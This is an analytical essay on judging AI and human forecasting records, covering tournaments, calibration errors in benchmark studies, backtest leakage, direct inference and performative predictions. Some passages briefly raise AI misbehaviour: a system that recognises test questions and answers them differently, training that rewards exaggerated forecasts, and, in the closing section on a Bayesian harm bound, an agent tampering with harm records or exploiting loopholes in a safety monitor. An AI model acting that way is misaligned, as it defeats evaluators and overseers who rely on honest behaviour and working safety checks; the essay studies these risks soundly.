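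How impressive a rank looks also depends on the comparison group. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that a bot using Claude Sonnet 4.5 placed 33rd among 1,130 people in the Spring 2026 Cup, in the top 3 percent. But it also placed 33rd among the 54 of them who had forecast more than three quarters of the questions. Most of the people it beat had answered too few questions to earn many points.

de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, calls such tournaments "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head contests, although he works with one of the AI entrants, Preseen. Two weeks before the Summer Cup ended, a bot led with 661 points and a human was second with 621. The human entrants are also not necessarily the best available. The result shows that AI systems can compete with keen human forecasters over a few months, but one win cannot establish which group is better.

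Betting profits raise the same selection problem. The Hindustan Times reports that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months, the sixth-best return in the market's history. If the prices were right and the developer added no more money, the chance of this was at most 35 in 1.94 million, or about 1 in 55,000, by Ville's inequality. This would be strong evidence of an edge if the trader had been chosen in advance, but among a million traders with no edge, as many as 18 could be expected to do as well. The AI firm FutureSearch made 6 percent on $100,000, and a bettor with no edge could have up to a 94 percent chance of doing the same.

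### Professionals against bots

Metaculus also runs FutureEval, a series of tournaments that compares bots with professional forecasters. In Spring 2026, 173 bots forecast 297 questions, and ten professionals answered 99 of them. The questions resolved within a few months. The bots could not see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus chose a team of ten bots based on their results on the questions the professionals did not answer, so luck on the shared questions could not help a bot get onto the team.

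For a yes-or-no question, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. The head-to-head score is

100 × ln(bot team's probability for the actual outcome ÷ professionals' probability for it).

A score of −5 means the bots gave the outcome about 5 percent less probability than the professionals, for example 57 percent instead of 60. *FutureEval Spring Results* reports an average score of −1.25, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. A year earlier, in the second quarter of 2025, the average was −20.03, a statistically significant lead for the professionals. Good Judgment said in July that the professionals had led every contest "by a large margin", but this was no longer true in the spring tournament.

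In summer the gap was smaller still, averaging −0.26 with a two-sided p-value of 0.935 (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Four of the ten professionals did better than every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, much worse than the ten selected bots, so the close result applies only to the best bots.

A p-value of 0.935 means that two equally good teams would show a gap at least this large 93.5 percent of the time, not that the teams have a 93.5 percent chance of being equal. The p-value can also be used to estimate how unequal they might be. It puts the 0.26-point gap about 0.08 standard errors from zero, so the standard error is about 3.2 points and the 95 percent interval runs from about −6.5 to 6.0 points.

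The summer data are therefore compatible with a professional lead larger than any in the spring interval, and with a bot lead of similar size. The summer average is closer to zero, but its interval is wider, so it gives less assurance that the true gap is small. Showing that the teams are practically equal requires a stated margin, as certifying calibration does. Even if the observed gap were zero, Metaculus would need more than four times as many questions as in summer for the whole interval to fit inside a margin of 3 points.

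The head-to-head score measures accuracy and does not separate calibration from discrimination. In spring the professionals won 64 percent of the questions but led only narrowly on average, because the bots won many of their questions by larger margins.

### KalshiBench

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) measures the calibration of five models on KalshiBench, a set of 300 yes-or-no questions from Kalshi that settled in October and November 2025. The models forecast from each question and its description. Their binned calibration errors ranged from 12 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 to 39.5 for GPT-5.2. The paper concludes that extended reasoning makes calibration worse.

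A scoring mistake probably explains part of the larger errors. The prompt asked for a "yes" or "no" answer, followed by the model's confidence that the answer was "yes". GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave a number below 50 only once. It probably stated its confidence in its own answer, so that "no, 95" meant a 5 percent chance of "yes". If this was scored as a 95 percent chance of "yes", a correct "no" would have received a squared error of 0.9025 instead of 0.0025.

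Two of the paper's tables support this explanation. For forecasts above 90 percent, one gives GPT-5.2's accuracy as 34 percent, while the other gives its error rate as only 28 percent. Both figures can be correct only if the 34 percent is the frequency of "yes" rather than of correct answers.

The table below compares each model's average confidence in the answers it chose with the share of those answers that were right. The difference is in percentage points.

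| Model | Calibration error reported | Answered "yes" | Gave 50 or more | Average confidence | Correct answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12.0 | 109 | 123 | 73.8% | 69.3% | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 28.4 | 96 | 257 | 73.7% | 64.3% | 9.4 |
| Kimi-K2 | 29.8 | 81 | 222 | 79.4% | 67.1% | 12.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 39.5 | 69 | 299 | 80.1% | 65.3% | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 29.7 | 72 | 180 | 81.7% | 65.7% | 16.0 |

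Only Claude's numbers roughly match its answers, so the mistake probably affects the other four models. All five still look overconfident, but GPT-5.2's excess confidence is about 15 points rather than 40, and is no worse than Qwen's. Claude's excess of 4.5 points could be due to chance, since its share of correct answers has a standard error of about 2.7 points. Each model's excess confidence is a lower limit on its binned calibration error, because overconfidence in some bins can cancel underconfidence in others. But on a record this short, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster with Claude's spread of forecasts would show a binned error of about 6 points.

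Nel contrasts the models with superforecasters, and puts the superforecasters' calibration error at 3 to 5 points but cites no source, so the figure can't support a claim that people are better calibrated. Moore, Swift and colleagues found a 3-point gap among Good Judgment Project forecasters, but it comes from different questions. It is also an average over all forecasts, which makes it more like the last column of the table than a binned error.

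### The Polymarket study

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models on a larger set of 3,000 settled Polymarket questions, on subjects from sport to geopolitics. The models saw only the question, with no search results or market prices. Half of the questions settled after 30 June 2025, which the study treats as later than the models' training data. On these, four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192, better than the score of about 0.216 from always forecasting the base rate. Qwen2.5-7B did worse than the base rate, at 0.234.

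The study measures both accuracy and calibration by splitting the Brier score of one Claude line, Opus, into Murphy's components. On the later questions, the calibration error was 0.012, with a 95 percent interval from 0.007 to 0.021. Its square root gives a typical gap of about 11 percentage points between forecast and frequency. Discrimination was only 0.034, out of an uncertainty of 0.215. Perfect recalibration would lower the Brier score only from 0.193 to 0.181, and most of the remaining error comes from not knowing which events will happen.

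These results measure what the models could do from memory. They provide little evidence about systems that search the news, compare sources and combine several models, as the leaders on ForecastBench and FutureEval do.

### Information that leaks from the future

The Polymarket study is a *backtest*: the models forecast questions whose answers were already known. A backtest can be misleading if a model has access to information from after the date it is supposed to be forecasting from. The outcome may be in the model's training data, or a search may return an article updated after the event. Li and colleagues cite two 2025 papers by Daniel Paleka and co-authors on this concern.

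Leakage can make an overconfident model look calibrated. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 events a 90 percent chance, and only 700 happen. In a backtest, articles published after the forecast date reveal that 200 of the other 300 did not happen, and the model changes those forecasts to zero. Of the 800 events still forecast at 90 percent, 700 happened, or 87.5 percent, and all 200 forecasts of zero were correct. On new questions, the model has no such articles, and only 70 percent of the events it rates at 90 percent happen.

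The dates Li and colleagues give suggest that some outcomes may have leaked into the models' training data. Three of their four Claude models have stated training cutoffs later than 30 June 2025. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose cutoff is January 2026, at least 480 of the 1,152 questions classed as later had settled before then. The effect seems to have been small, because Sonnet 4.6 did no better on the later questions than Sonnet 4.5, whose cutoff is six months earlier. A model may also fail to recall the outcome of an obscure market even if that outcome was in its training data.

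Live tournaments avoid leaked information because entrants forecast before anyone knows the answer. Developers can still use backtests to choose between versions of a system, and the version that benefits most from leaks may look best. Any gap between its backtested and live performance will become visible only as new questions resolve.

### Questions that settle early

A live record is biased toward short-horizon questions because they settle first. In April 2026, Good Judgment noted that the settled questions on ForecastBench were mostly dataset questions and those with the shortest horizons. ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard, which scores only dataset questions, can rank a system about ten days after it enters. In March, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on this leaderboard, but by mid-April three of them had dropped below as more questions settled. By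 July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters, but still only on dataset questions.

Early questions are also often easy. About half of the market questions in Dominus's data had prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100 percent. Almost any sensible forecaster scores well on these questions, and they provide little evidence of whether its mid-range probabilities are calibrated. Of the 90 market questions that the superforecasters answered in July 2024, only 57 had settled two years later.

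Suppose that a system gives a 2 percent chance of change to 900 questions with a one-week horizon and to 100 questions with a one-year horizon. After a month, the record covers only the short questions. Change happened in 18 of them, exactly 2 percent, so the system looks perfectly calibrated. After a year, change has happened in 40 of the long questions. The combined frequency is still only 5.8 percent, although the forecasts for the long questions were too low by 38 percentage points. To find the error, an evaluator has to wait for the long questions to settle and then separate the record by horizon.

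## From a good record to the next forecast

Users need probabilities for questions that are still open, which a track record doesn't cover. Suppose a forecaster gave 1,000 events a 70 percent chance, 700 of them happened, and it now gives a new event a 70 percent chance. A user who adopts that figure infers the probability of one event from a frequency in a class of events. Philosophers call this *direct inference* and disagree about when it is legitimate.

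### Kyburg and Levi on direct inference

Every event belongs to many classes. The new question may concern a court case, be due to be resolved within a month and come from a particular website. The forecaster's 70 percent forecasts may have come true at a different rate in each of these classes. In 1949 Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class that has a reliable frequency. The philosophers Henry Kyburg and Isaac Levi disagreed about what to do when little is known about the narrow class.

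A standard example is a Swede called Petersen. If 90 percent of Swedes are Protestants and nothing else about Petersen is relevant, the probability that he is a Protestant is 90 percent. Suppose that he also lives in Malmö, where the proportion is known only to lie between 85 and 95 percent. On Kyburg's view, the probability stays at 90 percent, because the range for Malmö contains the figure for all Swedes. The narrower class determines the probability only if its range conflicts with the broader class's range, meaning that neither contains the other.

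Levi sets a further condition, which Mellor (2010) illustrates in *Levi's Chances* with Levi's example of a coin that has a 50 percent chance of heads on tosses of one kind, S. The toss in question is also of another kind, T, such as tosses by a conjuror. Levi holds that someone who knows this may give heads a probability of 50 percent only after judging that being of kind T makes no difference to the chance.

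Suppose the new question is about a court case, and the forecaster's 70 percent forecasts about court cases come true less often than its other 70 percent forecasts. The table shows what a user could conclude, depending on how many of the 1,000 forecasts were about court cases.

| Court cases in the record | Number that happened | 95% interval for court cases | Kyburg's probability | Allowing for differences between subjects |
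|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0–100% | about 70% | 70% |
| 10 | 5 | 19–81% | about 70% | 63% |
| 100 | 45 | 35–55% | 35–55% | 49% |

With 100 court cases in the record, both Kyburg and Levi would drop the 70 percent figure. If the record has only ten, someone following Kyburg's rule would keep the figure, because the interval for court cases contains the interval for the full record, which runs from 67 to 73 percent. Someone following Levi can't adopt any figure without first judging whether it matters that the forecast is about a court case. An error can go undetected for a long time under Kyburg's rule. If only 60 percent of the court forecasts rated at 70 percent come true, it typically takes about 56 of them for the two intervals to conflict.

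Kyburg (1983), in *Levi, Petersen, and Direct Inference*, argues that Levi's strict standards, applied generally, lead to largely trivial results. Every new question has some feature that no earlier question had, if only its date, so a user who needs evidence that each feature is irrelevant can never narrow the probability to less than the full range from 0 to 100 percent.

The philosopher Paul Thorn has argued, against Kyburg, that even modest information about a narrower class is enough to block an inference from the broader one, provided that nobody has gerrymandered the narrower class. On this view, five successes in ten court cases already undermine the 70 percent. *Kyburg, Levi, and Petersen* argues that Kyburg and Levi both missed what their dispute shows. It traces Levi's mistake to his account of beliefs that don't come from direct inference. Users of a forecasting record need such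 beliefs, because they can't learn from a record without court cases whether court cases are different.

A record that covers many subjects partly solves this problem because it shows how much subjects have differed so far. The last column of the table assumes that the frequency behind a 70 percent forecast varies between subjects with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If *r* of *n* court-case events forecast at 70 percent happened, a suitable beta distribution gives the next one a probability of (14 + *r*)/(20 + *n*). Hierarchical Platt scaling makes a similar compromise between the whole record and one source of questions. Levi's demand still applies, because the user must judge that court cases differ from the other subjects only about as much as those subjects differ from one another. But this is a weaker assumption than complete irrelevance, and the user can revise it as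 the outcomes of court cases become known.

### When the forecaster has changed

The new forecast may also come from a different forecaster than the one that earned the record. Astral Codex Ten describes an AI forecasting system as a general-purpose model inside a "scaffold", a program that leads it through a long research process with prompts, tools and helper copies of the model. Developers also control what the system reads. According to the Hindustan Times, the British firm Mantic gives its system paywalled datasets, and Preseen is trying to score pundits' track records to decide whose views to include. Even if the system keeps its name, as it often does, a change to the model, the scaffold or the data makes it a different forecaster.

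Such changes can have large effects. Including market prices in the prompt greatly affected ForecastBench's own models, and adding a Brier penalty in training greatly affected Damani and colleagues' model. A user who relied on the record of one version could be badly wrong about the other.

Developers can partly make up for a missing record by giving the new version snapshots of old data and running it on past questions. As the Hindustan Times points out, they can do this as often as they like, which no human forecaster can. But such backtests can leak the answers, and if the developers keep whichever version scored best, its score partly reflects luck. Developers can also run the old and new versions side by side on open questions. If the two forecasts differ by 2 points on average, the gap between the average forecast and the overall frequency can't have changed by more than 2 points, whatever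 the outcomes. If the forecasts often differ by 20 points, the old record is weak evidence about the new version.

A forecasting record can't show whether the current version of a system is calibrated on distant events if each version is replaced before those forecasts resolve. For example, a developer that releases a new version every year will never have a resolved five-year forecast from the current version.

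### Different subjects and longer horizons

An unchanged system can still fail on unfamiliar questions, as one forecasting model did when Dai and colleagues tested it on Kalshi. A system that can recognise test questions could also answer them differently from users' questions.

Differences in horizon are harder to study because long-range forecasts take so long to resolve. The Metaculus Cup covers only four months. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that he thinks human judgement is still better than AI at forecasting years ahead, but competent AI forecasters have not existed long enough to test this rigorously.

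Some human forecasts are old enough to score. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, examined probabilities that specialists and generalists gave in 1988 and 1997 for events over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The questions were about which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and, in 1997 only, which borders would change. Tetlock and colleagues chose these subjects because they change slowly and have known causes, which gave forecasters a reasonable chance of success. They required each subject to have a rate of change between 5 and 25 percent over 25 years.

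At short range, specialists beat generalists on nuclear proliferation but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster on borders as forecasts looked further ahead. This is some evidence that a short-range record can help predict long-range performance, but it comes from only two subjects. In the follow-up *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, Tetlock says the surprise finding was that specialists could separate countries that acquired nuclear weapons from those that did not, which is evidence of discrimination rather than calibration.

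The result also depends on how a few events turned out. When Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons before 2022, the specialists' advantage grew. When they rescored them as if a nuclear war had occurred, the advantage disappeared. They acknowledge small samples, a crude definition of expertise, a flawed probability scale and a schedule that left people little time to think.

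Forecasters can also go wrong in converting short-range probabilities into long-range ones. If an event has a constant, independent chance *f* of happening each year, the chance that it happens within *T* years is

1 − (1 − *f*)ᵀ.

A yearly chance of 1 percent therefore becomes 63.4 percent over a century. Adding the yearly chances would instead give 100 percent, and averaging them would give 1 percent.

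Compounding calibrated one-year forecasts can produce a miscalibrated long-term forecast, even when the arithmetic is correct. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 countries a 2 percent chance of a border change in the coming year. Half of them actually have no chance of a change, and the others have a 4 percent chance every year. The one-year forecasts are calibrated, but compounding them over 25 years gives a 40 percent chance of a change, while only 32 percent of the countries are expected to have one. The unstable countries tend to change early, so stable countries make up a growing share of those that remain.

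Many long-range questions may never have an outcome to check. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, notes that old forecasts are often too imprecise to score and that agencies may stop collecting the data that would settle them. Astral Codex Ten asked two AI systems how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. FutureSearch's system gave 7 percent and Preseen's gave 8.8 percent, while a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10 percent depending on how she read the question. FutureSearch's forecast also included a warning that the United States does not routinely measure colds across the population. The three forecasts are close, but agreement is weak evidence of accuracy when forecasters draw on similar sources, and we may never know whether the rate halved.

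### Near-term accuracy and existential risk

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked specialists and superforecasters for probabilities of threats to humanity over short and long periods. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the specialists were more pessimistic, especially about long-run threats from AI. The two groups had four months of discussion and incentives to share their best arguments, but neither materially changed its views.

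One possible way to judge between the two sides is to check whether the people with the best scores on short-run questions gave higher or lower long-run risks. This can work only if the sides also disagree about the near future. Suppose one side typically gives 62 percent where the other gives 60. Even if the first side is exactly right, it would take about 3,600 independent questions, on average, for the outcomes to favour it by 20 to 1. The sides could learn more from a few short-run questions on which their views of AI lead to very different forecasts.

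A clear winner on short-run questions would still leave Levi's question open. Skill at predicting next year's benchmark results may have little to do with skill at estimating the risk of extinction by 2100, and there are no resolved long-run forecasts from which to measure how closely the two are related.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

So far, the announcement has had no effect on the event. But suppose a health agency publishes the probability that an outbreak will overwhelm a city's hospitals. A high figure makes people stay at home, which lowers the chance. If announcing *p* makes the chance 0.8 − 0.5*p*, a forecast of 80 percent produces a chance of 40 percent, and a forecast of 20 percent produces a chance of 70. The only accurate forecast solves

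*p* = 0.8 − 0.5*p*, which gives *p* = 0.8/1.5, or about 53 percent.

An agency can use feedback to find this value. Suppose it forecasts an 80 percent chance that each outbreak will overwhelm the hospitals, and after enough outbreaks it learns that only 40 percent did. If it then forecasts 40 percent, the frequency rises to 60, and if it forecasts 60, the frequency falls to 50. Each correction halves the forecast's distance from the accurate value. If the public reacts more strongly to forecasts, the corrections may not bring the agency any closer. For example, if a forecast of *p* makes the chance 1 − *p*, an agency that starts at 80 percent will alternate between 80 and 20 indefinitely, although a forecast of 50 would be accurate.

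An accurate forecast always exists if the chance of the event changes continuously with the forecast announced, because a continuous curve over forecasts from 0 to 100 percent must meet the line where chance equals forecast. If the chance jumps at some forecast, as it does for the weather in the constructions of Oakes and Dawid, there may be no accurate forecast.

A forecast can also cause the outcome it predicts. Suppose depositors withdraw their money when they hear that a bank may fail, so that announcing *p* makes the chance of failure exactly *p*. Every forecast would then be calibrated. A forecaster who knew nothing about banking could toss a coin for each bank and announce 0 or 100 percent. The resulting record would have perfect calibration, perfect discrimination and a Brier score of 0, but it would reflect only the forecaster's influence.

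Proper scoring rules fail here too. The proof that the Brier score rewards honesty holds the chance fixed while the announcement varies. Suppose a candidate gains support from good forecasts, so that announcing *p* makes the chance of victory 0.3 + 0.5*p*. The accurate forecast is 60 percent. Writing *h* for the chance, the expected Brier score is

*h*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *h*)*p*² = 0.3 − 0.1*p*,

which keeps improving as *p* rises. An accurate 60 percent scores 0.24, while 100 percent scores 0.20, even though the candidate then wins only 80 percent of the time. Training a model on this score would teach it to exaggerate. Caspar Oesterheld and co-authors address how to reward honest forecasts of this kind in *Incentivizing Honest Performative Predictions With Proper Scoring Rules* (2023), where "performative" means that a prediction affects its own outcome.

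An evaluator could seal the forecasts until the questions are resolved, so that the forecasts can't affect the outcomes. But the sealed record would be a poor guide to the accuracy of published forecasts. In the hospital example, a sealed forecast of 80 percent is accurate, but the probability falls to 40 percent if everyone hears the forecast.

### Events that give no feedback

Catastrophes are very rare, and by the 3/*n* rule, even a long run without one sets only a loose upper limit on the risk. Comparing two forecasters helps less than usual. If one gives a catastrophe a 0.1 percent chance each year and the other gives it 1 percent, 30 quiet years favour the lower figure by only 1.3 to 1. Reaching 20 to 1 would take about 330 quiet years. A forecasting record can never include human extinction, because nobody would be left to record it.

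Evaluators can score forecasts of smaller accidents and near misses, which happen more often than catastrophes. To extend the result to catastrophes, they must judge that the same skill applies to both, and the record contains almost no evidence to test that judgment.

Precautions also keep outcomes out of the record. If a safety system blocks every action it considers too dangerous, nobody learns whether those actions would have caused harm. The system's risk estimates for them could all be far too high, and the record would contain no outcomes that reveal the error.

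### A cautious bound on harm

When there are no outcomes to check a risk estimate against, a safety system can try to make sure that the estimate is not too low. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, derive an upper bound on the probability that a proposed action will cause harm. They consider a set of theories of the world, one of which is correct. Averaging the theories' estimates can hide a danger that most of them miss. The highest estimate can't be below the true probability, but relying on it would let the most pessimistic theory rule out an action however badly that theory fits the data. They therefore take the highest estimate among the theories that remain plausible.

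A theory's *posterior* weight is its prior weight multiplied by the probability it gave to the data, rescaled so that all the weights add up to one. In the easier case, where the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the true theory eventually gets the largest weight. The system then picks the theory with the highest product of weight and probability of harm, so the true theory's product can't be higher than the chosen theory's. Since the true theory has at least as much weight, its probability of harm can't be higher than the chosen theory's either. The result doesn't establish how many observations this takes.

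An agent that chooses its own actions does not produce independent observations, so the general case needs another argument. Let *w* be the true theory's prior weight and *w*ₙ its weight after *n* observations. Then 1/*w*ₙ equals 1/*w* times a likelihood ratio, which is the data's probability under the prior-weighted mixture of all the theories divided by its probability under the true theory. Under the true theory, this ratio does not rise on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's weight never falls below δ*w*.

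The system now ranks the theories by weight. It keeps each theory whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. The combined weight is never more than one, so if α is below δ*w*, the true theory stays on the list with probability at least 1 − δ. If it does, the highest probability of harm under any listed theory is at least the true probability, for every action and at every time.

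The choice of α matters a great deal, as an invented example shows.

| Theory | Posterior weight | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.1% |
| B | 25% | 1% |
| C | 4.9% | 5% |
| D | 0.1% | 60% |

The weighted average is about 0.6 percent. When α is 0.01, the list contains the first three theories and the bound is 5 percent. When α is 0.0005, the list also includes theory D and the bound rises to 60 percent.

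Bengio and colleagues tested the bound in a simulated game in which an agent repeatedly chooses among ten actions. Each action's average reward depends on a hidden string of ten binary digits, and the game ends in an explosion if a reward exceeds a threshold. The agent starts with equal weight on all 1,024 possible strings, so the true one has positive weight. For a 5 percent error rate, α must be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005.

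Over 10,000 games at each setting, the system rejected almost every action when α was very small, which prevented most explosions but left the agent earning little. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. Intermediate values did about as well as averaging over the theories. At large values of α, the estimate was still above the true probability of harm more often than the theorem required. But it was usually too low for the actions that mattered most, those whose true probability of harm was 50 percent. The safer actions accounted for the good overall figure, much as a forecaster can be calibrated overall but not on court cases.

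The guarantee holds only if the true theory is among those considered and has positive prior weight. This is a strong form of the assumption behind the merging of opinions, and nobody can check it for the real world as they can for 1,024 strings. The system also needs a correct description of harm. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory about harm with a theory about *recorded* harm. As long as the recording works, both theories give the observations the same probability, so no amount of data changes their relative weights. A sufficiently cautious list of theories will contain both, which could let the system avoid a first act of tampering with the records. In practice, neural networks would have to estimate the weights, and Bengio and colleagues leave open how to correct for the networks' errors or stop an agent from finding loopholes in the estimates.

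A good record on ordinary questions would not show that such a system's bounds are sound. Two theories can make the same predictions on every ordinary question but different ones about a catastrophe, and the record then leaves their relative weights unchanged from the prior. The estimation errors are just as hard to detect. If the network omits a theory with a weight of 0.00005, the average forecast on any ordinary question changes by at most about 0.005 percentage points, and near 50 percent it would take roughly 600 million forecasts to detect a difference of that size. Yet if the omitted theory is the only one that gives a proposed action a high probability of harm, leaving it out could lower the bound from 60 percent to almost zero.
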